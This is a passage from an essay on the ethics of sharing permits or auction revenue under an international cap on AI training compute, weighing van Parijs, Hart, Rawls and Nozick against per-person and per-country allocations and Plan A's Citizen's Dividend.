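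Van Parijs's answer doesn't fully meet the objection. A baker who can't attract good staff because of the tax may close, and she could fairly say that society was claiming an arrangement she had built. De Wispelaere, in *Sharing Job Resources*, rejects the defence that society owns the jobs, and looks for a basis in institutions instead. Birnbaum (2012), in *Jobs as Gifts*, calls the idea of equal claims to job rents controversial and offers only a qualified defence of it. Compute permits are an easier case, because a public institution creates all of their scarcity and no private employer built the arrangement.

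Van der Veen objects that job rents aren't as free as manna, since someone has to do the work before there is any income to tax. In his example, three people have the same number of tokens to spend at an auction. The items for sale are an unconditional inheritance of €10,000, one of the same size that requires having tea with an aunt, and a part-time job paying €10,000. The inheritance that requires tea sells for two thirds of the price of the unconditional one, and the job sells for two sevenths of it. One person buys the unconditional inheritance and gets €10,000. The same number of tokens gets the second person €15,000 in inheritances that require tea, and the third €35,000 from part-time work.

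Van der Veen counts €10,000 of the €20,000 average as a gift, because anyone could have had that much without doing anything, and the other €10,000 as a reward for effort. If a tax raised €10,000 per person, he would give everyone €5,000 unconditionally and offer the other €5,000 in return for similar work. People who bought the free inheritance could have bid for the job but didn't want it, so they have no complaint about missing its reward.

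Whether this matters for compute depends on the rules for permits. If a farmer can sell her permit without owning a chip, the permit is like the inheritance with no conditions, and van der Veen's reason for attaching work to the payment no longer applies. If holders lose any permit they don't use themselves, they have to build or rent a data centre to benefit, and the permit is more like the aunt's inheritance. Equal shares of untradable permits would mainly help people who already had chips.

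The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar has another objection. According to *Who Exploits Who*, it applies to any theory that gives people equal ownership of resources and the income from them, rather than equal opportunities to work with them. Van Parijs imagined two people with the same talents, Crazy, who wants to work long hours, and Lazy, who doesn't. If they own equal plots of land, Lazy can rent his to Crazy. Van Donselaar thinks this lets Lazy exploit Crazy, because Lazy charges for land he doesn't want to farm, and Crazy would be better off if Lazy had no claim to it.

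A farmer in Malawi who sells her permit to a laboratory has a better claim to payment than Lazy does. Like Lazy, she charges for something she never meant to use. But she is exposed to whatever danger the laboratory's training run creates, whereas Lazy loses nothing when Crazy ploughs his field. She therefore has an interest in whether anybody uses the permit, though this may justify compensation for the danger rather than an equal share of the rent.

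Van Parijs's argument comes closer to strict equality than any other in this section. A government that is neutral between ways of life can't give the surfer less because it disapproves of surfing. But the argument is simplest when people have the same talents, as his characters Crazy and Lazy do. Someone with a serious disability may need more than an equal share to have the same chances in life, and a fair system would probably have to provide for that first.

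### What people produce by holding back

A permit yields a windfall only while other chips stand idle. If their owners switched them on, the windfall would disappear, along with whatever safety the cap provides. The permits would be worthless if people didn't obey the treaty, so perhaps the people who obey it should share what their restraint produces. This is a reply to governments that claim the permits because they wrote the treaty.

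1. A cap brings safety and scarcity rent only if nearly everyone who could break it complies.
2. Everyone who complies gives up some freedom.
3. People who give up freedom to produce a common benefit should each get a fair share of it.
4. They all give up the same freedom, so their shares should be equal.

This builds on an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In a 1955 essay, *Are There Any Natural Rights?*, he argued that when people restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights* explains his reasoning. Hart thought that if people have any moral rights, they have at least "the equal right of men to be free", so anyone who controls another person's freedom needs a justification. Someone who benefits from a rule without following it has more freedom than the others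 do, and making him follow it restores equality.

Rawls developed the idea in 1964 and called it fair play. In the passage Simmons quotes in *Justification and Legitimacy*, Rawls describes a "mutually beneficial and just scheme" whose benefits depend on everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperating. People who accept those benefits then have a duty to do their part.

Hart and Rawls were explaining why people must follow a rule, not how to divide what it produces. Rawls requires the scheme to be just before anyone has a duty of fair play to support it. If unequal permits are unjust, there may be no such duty to respect the cap. But we would need another argument to show that they are unjust, because relying on fair play alone would be circular.

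Hart's version can answer some of this. If ten companies get all the permits for free, they benefit from other people's restraint without restraining themselves as much, which is what fair play was meant to prevent. Writers usually apply the principle to free riders who ignore the rules, but it also seems to apply to companies that the rules favour. Equal permits would remove the advantage, but so would charging the companies full price for their permits, so Hart's idea gives no particular reason to prefer equal permits to an auction.

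*Between Market and Merit*, a doctoral thesis, argues more generally that the division of labour calls for an equal division of the benefits of cooperation. Nozick objects to such arguments on the grounds that we often know who contributed what. Under a cap, nobody can say which unbuilt data centre would have caused a disaster, so the safety is a joint product. But it is easier to estimate how much compute each participant gave up, which poses a problem for equal shares.

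### Benefits that nobody asked for

Nozick also attacks the principle of fairness. Suppose your 364 neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult, including you, one day a year to play records and tell stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day when your turn comes, even though 138 neighbours have already taken theirs. His reasons are that you may never have thought a year of entertainment was worth a day of your time, and that people can't oblige you to contribute by giving you things you didn't ask for.

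A government could say the same of a compute cap that other countries imposed for its benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes George Klosko's reply to this objection. Receiving a trivial benefit, like neighbourhood entertainment, may create no duty, but some goods are essential to people's well-being. Protection from extinction is hard to call trivial. However, the reply works only for a government that believes in the danger, since one that doesn't will see the cap as a large burden with little benefit.

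Nozick's subtler complaint, which fits compute better, is that you might prefer a different project from the one your neighbours chose, and joining theirs would make it harder to change. A country that wanted to stop all large training runs might refuse to join a treaty that permits ten of them. It would be better off with the treaty than with no limit, but could still reasonably object to it.

Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, discusses a newer criticism, that people who owe something for a benefit should be able to choose how they repay it. A country can't easily send doctors instead of limiting its own compute, because doctors don't reduce total compute. But the criticism may help permit holders. If they owe something to everyone who holds back, they could offer cheap medicine or free access to their models rather than a share of the permits, and fair play would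 require only that the return be fair.

### A country that gives up little now

If a country too poor to build a large data centre signs the treaty and promises never to exceed the cap, has it given up anything that earns it an equal share?

A country that joins the cap may contribute more than it seems to. If it stayed out, foreign companies could avoid the cap by building their data centres there. Agreeing not to become a haven is a real restraint, and the cap may depend on it. But a small island could host such companies almost as easily as India could, so this contribution has little to do with population.

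The poor country also gives up the chance to build data centres later. Without the treaty, a rich country of the same size would have used 500,000 chip-years a year over the ten years of the cap, or five million in total. The poor country would have used none for the first five years, then 50,000, 100,000, 150,000, 200,000 and 250,000 over the next five, or 750,000 in total. The table shows how the two countries would share the permits under different measures of what each gave up.

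| How the authority measures sacrifice | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Compute given up in the first year | 100% | 0% |
| Compute given up over ten years, if the poor country was certain to grow | 87% | 13% |
| The same, if it had only an even chance of growing | 93% | 7% |
| Freedom given up, since both accept the same rule | 50% | 50% |

The rows that count compute give shares that are far from equal and closer to grandfathering, because a country that planned to use the most compute also gives up the most when everyone has to stop. An appeal to joint restraint can therefore justify giving most of the permits to the countries that already have the chips, even if the people making it hope for equal shares.

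They can reply that Hart was concerned with freedom, and that people can lose a freedom they had no realistic chance of using. If a law let only five families stand for president, someone who would never have won an election could still object. Japan made a related point about equal standing when it asked for an equal naval limit. The reply is convincing if the authority exempts favoured countries for no good reason. It is weaker if the authority gives more permits to countries that have lost more, because the authority can then explain the inequality to the others.

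A dollar of lost income also matters more to a poor country than to a rich one. If the data centres the poor country would have built in the ninth year would have paid for its first cancer hospitals, counting chip-years badly understates its loss. An authority that took this into account would move from proportional shares towards priority for need, and might give the poor country more than half.

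Nozick considered a problem much like a compute cap. He imagined many people who punish wrongdoers privately, using unreliable methods, and whose small individual risks to others add up to a serious one. Some of them have to stop, and Nozick argues that nobody else is entitled to pick which. The private enforcers might agree among themselves to hand out a limited number of rights to punish at random, perhaps allowing them to be sold, so that the total danger falls below a threshold. But he saw that the agreement might not hold, because each enforcer would do better by staying out and using the room the others had left under the threshold, as a country outside a compute treaty could.

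Nozick's lottery gives equal chances only to people who already carry out the risky activity, so the poor country would be excluded. It might have a claim under his separate principle that those who prohibit risky activities must compensate the people the ban disadvantages. But that would be compensation for a loss, which brings back the problem of measuring that loss.

The authority could try to measure the loss year by year. The poor country would then get nothing for five years, but its share would reach a third by the tenth, when without a treaty it would have used 250,000 chip-years and the rich country 500,000. But nobody can observe the data centres a country would have built without a treaty, and both governments would have good reason to exaggerate their plans. Nozick remarks that equal division of his unclaimed pie is a focal point, a solution people tend to settle on because it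 stands out. Two governments that can't agree on what each has lost might settle on equal shares for the same reason, even if neither thinks equal shares are exactly fair.

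## What would be shared equally, and among whom

Governments that settle on equal shares still have to decide whether to divide the permits, the computing time that permits allow, or the money from selling permits. They also have to decide whether the shares go to people or to countries.

If the budget is a natural commons, people can claim part of the budget itself, whether or not their governments signed the treaty. If the treaty created the permits, they are mainly a new source of money to share. People aren't owed free computing time on either view, because computing also takes chips and electricity that somebody else paid for.

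### Two minutes on one chip

Suppose the budget is 10^27 FLOP a year and the world has 8.2 billion people. Each person's share is

10^27 / (8.2 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

An H100 at full speed does about 10^15 operations a second, so it would use up one person's annual share in about two minutes. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses a tenth of the budget, which equals the shares of 820 million people, more than twice the population of the United States.

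This budget would keep only about 32,000 H100s running for a year, while the world already has more than 20 million frontier AI chips. If a cap let all of those chips run all year, and each was as fast as an H100, each person's share would be nearly 22 hours of H100 time. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would still need the shares of about 1.3 million people.

### Permits, computing time or money

Nobody can train a useful model with two minutes on one chip, so people with equal permits would have to pool them or sell them. If a permit for a chip-year sells for $15,000, as in the earlier example, one person's share is worth about six cents. A laboratory couldn't sensibly make 820 million separate purchases, so brokers or governments would have to collect the permits, sell them in bulk and pass on the money. This is nearly the same as holding an auction and dividing the proceeds.

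One difference between a permit and a payment is that a permit's owner can refuse to sell it. If a tenth of the world's people left their permits unused, developers could carry out nine runs of 10^26 FLOP a year instead of ten. Equal permits would therefore give people who fear AI a small say over the cap.

Another risk of letting people sell permits is that poor people will sell them too cheaply and have nothing left. Growiec and colleagues discuss a similar problem with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. They argue that people shouldn't be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings, because otherwise the policy would stop reducing inequality. But a permit that nobody can transfer is useless to almost everyone. The authority could instead issue new permits every year and let people sell only the current year's, so that someone who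 makes a bad sale loses only one year's share.

Dividing computing time makes more sense if people use their shares to run models rather than train them. By Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of the average chatbot exchange, a person's share would cover about 150 exchanges a year, or three a week. Someone who can't afford a subscription might prefer that to six cents. Companies were paying $3.28 an hour to rent an H100 in 2026, so the two minutes would cost about 11 cents. But if everybody used their time to run models, none would be left for training new ones.

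People who wanted more computing time couldn't easily get it from their own devices. Astral Codex Ten explains that delays and limited memory make many small chips much less useful together than their combined speed suggests. People without electricity or an internet connection could use money but not computing time.

If the authority shares the proceeds instead, it can sell permits in whatever amounts developers need and pay everyone the same. Developers then don't have to assemble millions of tiny shares, and people can benefit without understanding how compute is measured. This separates who uses compute from who profits from it, as Coase proposed for radio.

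Growiec and colleagues compare selling permits and sharing the revenue to taxing capital and paying everyone a basic income. They think permits would be harder for companies to avoid than an ordinary tax, because companies have to buy permits before they build anything. But a small group would still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues expect owners under a capital tax to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own earnings, and owners would have the same reason to do so under a permit system.

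### A share for each person or each country

Governments sign treaties, so they would probably receive the permits or the money first. The table shows how much of the 10^27 FLOP three countries would get if the authority divided it by population, and if it divided it equally among the 193 members of the United Nations. The populations are rounded.

| Country | Population | Share if every person counts equally (FLOP) | Share if every country counts equally (FLOP) | H100 time per resident if every country counts equally |
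|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.4 billion | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 4 seconds |
| United States | 340 million | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 15 seconds |
| Tonga | 100,000 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 14 hours |

If the budget were divided equally among people, India could carry out one run of 10^26 FLOP and have some of its share left over. The United States couldn't carry out even half a run on its own share, but it could complete one by buying what India had left. If the budget were divided equally among countries, twenty governments would have to combine their shares for a single run, and Tonga would get about 14,000 times as much per person as India.

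That last result seems unfair if the claims belong to people. Treating states equally makes more sense for other things, such as votes on the level of the cap or a small guaranteed minimum like the orbital position reserved for every country. Tonga has as much reason as India to want a vote, since an AI disaster would threaten both, but that doesn't give it a claim to the same amount of money.

Allocating shares by population also doesn't guarantee that people receive the money. India's government could receive 1.4 billion shares, sell them and spend the money on a new airport. If Indians already owned the budget in common with everyone else, their government would be holding the money for them and would need a good reason not to pass it on. The government could more plausibly treat the money as ordinary public revenue if the shares existed only because governments had agreed to create them.

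Some proposals would share AI's wealth equally, but only within one country. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, as Fortune (2026) describes it, would give an American public fund half the ownership of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend, or $350 billion, could pay every American $1,000 a year. The bill doesn't need a compute cap, because it shares companies' profits rather than scarcity rent. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend.

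### Plan A's Citizen's Dividend

Plan A sets national caps on robots and compute. The American government auctions its permits and pays most of the revenue to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend.

According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, which interviewed two of the plan's creators, also gives $1 million a year rising to $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. That adjustment may explain some of the difference, but Benzinga's figures are probably the better guide to the published plan.

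Benzinga reports that the United States would pay about 4 billion adults outside the United States an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The payments would exclude China's citizens because China is having its own AI boom. An American adult would get about 37 times as much as the average foreign recipient at first, and 100 times as much by 2035.

With roughly 270 million American adults, the first year's dividend would cost about $12 trillion, and the payments abroad would add nearly $5 trillion. If the total were divided equally among all recipients, each would get about $4,000. The average foreign recipient would get more than three times as much as under the plan, and Americans would lose over nine tenths of their dividend.

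Much of this money would come from robot permits. At the scenario's price of $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would bring in $16 trillion, nearly enough to pay for everything without selling any compute permits. A cap on compute alone would support a smaller dividend, though how much smaller depends on the price of compute permits.

Plan A makes the foreign payment smaller because a larger one seemed implausible, so the amount shouldn't be read as a view of what foreigners deserve. That would be a reasonable way to write a forecast, but Plan A is a recommendation. Astral Codex Ten says the scenario already assumes that America makes only good choices, so it could also have assumed more generosity, or at least said what a fair payment would be.

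Without a principle behind it, the payment is hard to distinguish from a gift. Astral Codex Ten describes other countries joining as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. It calls including them "a nice gesture" because they couldn't do much with AI anyway. But some would contribute a good deal. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal to put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that if the agreement collapsed, a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Mongolians would accept a risk most other people don't face, which gives them a good claim to compensation on top of any equal share.

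People would also depend heavily on these payments. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Workers abroad could lose theirs too, and their own governments might have little to give them. Growiec and colleagues point out that in a country behind the technological frontier, some of the income from capital and AI may go to foreign owners, which leaves less to redistribute at home. If the payments from Washington are a gift, a later president could stop them when people need them most.

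Paying only adults gives less to families with children and to countries with young populations than paying everyone would. If people have an equal claim because nobody made the resource, it is hard to explain why a child's claim shouldn't count. A government could pay the child's share to a parent, or save it until the child grows up.

### What China and the United States might accept

National caps determine how much each government can sell, so China and the United States would have to agree on them before either could pay a dividend. This may be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate, because a per-person cap on robots would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already had.

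The bargaining over chips would probably be different, since American companies have more of them and China has about four times as many people as the United States. If the two countries divided a budget by population, China would get about 80%. If they divided it by existing holdings, and American companies held 80% of the two countries' chips, China would get 20%. An equal split between the two governments would give China 50%, halfway between those shares. Britain and the United States accepted equal limits for their battleships, so an equal split is conceivable. But India could fairly ask why its people should count for less than America's.

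Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year avoids some of this argument by applying the same rate to everyone. Governments would have good reason to care about the rate. In Astral Codex Ten's example, if America and China start level and America's economy grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%, America's is nine times as large after ten years. But an equal rate also preserves any lead that exists when the limit begins, which makes it a form of grandfathering. If one country starts with 2 billion chips and the other with 1 billion, after two years of fourfold growth they have 32 billion and 16 billion.

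Sharing the proceeds wouldn't settle this dispute. A government that fears its rival's AI wants enough compute under its own control, and a payment to its citizens wouldn't make it safer. The two governments could still bargain over national caps for security, put the permit revenue into a common fund and divide the fund equally among people. This would cost the United States a lot of money, so its government would have to accept that people elsewhere were owed a share, or at least that it needed their cooperation.

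### Spending the money on auditors

Christoph suggests spending auction revenue on audits in countries that lack the capacity for them. He also suggests that groups of countries recognize one another's audits, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat the same checks in each one. Much of the world now depends on a few countries for chips and cloud computing. He hopes mutual recognition would give smaller economies an alternative to relying on those countries without any oversight or trying to build everything themselves.

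Whether funding auditors is better than paying a dividend depends partly on how much money there is. At $15,000 per chip-year, the 10^27 FLOP budget would raise about $475 million, or the six cents per person mentioned earlier. The same money could give each of 150 countries about $3 million a year, enough for a small team of auditors. At Plan A's scale, the authority could pay for auditing first with a tiny part of the revenue and still send everyone a large dividend.

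Someone who thinks people own the budget in common could object that the authority spent their six cents without asking. Under the windfall argument, the authority can depart from equal payments for a good reason, such as funding competent auditors, who help protect everyone from a dangerous training run. Even a part-owner might agree to pool six cents for that, but if the sum were Plan A's trillions, they could reasonably expect to be paid.
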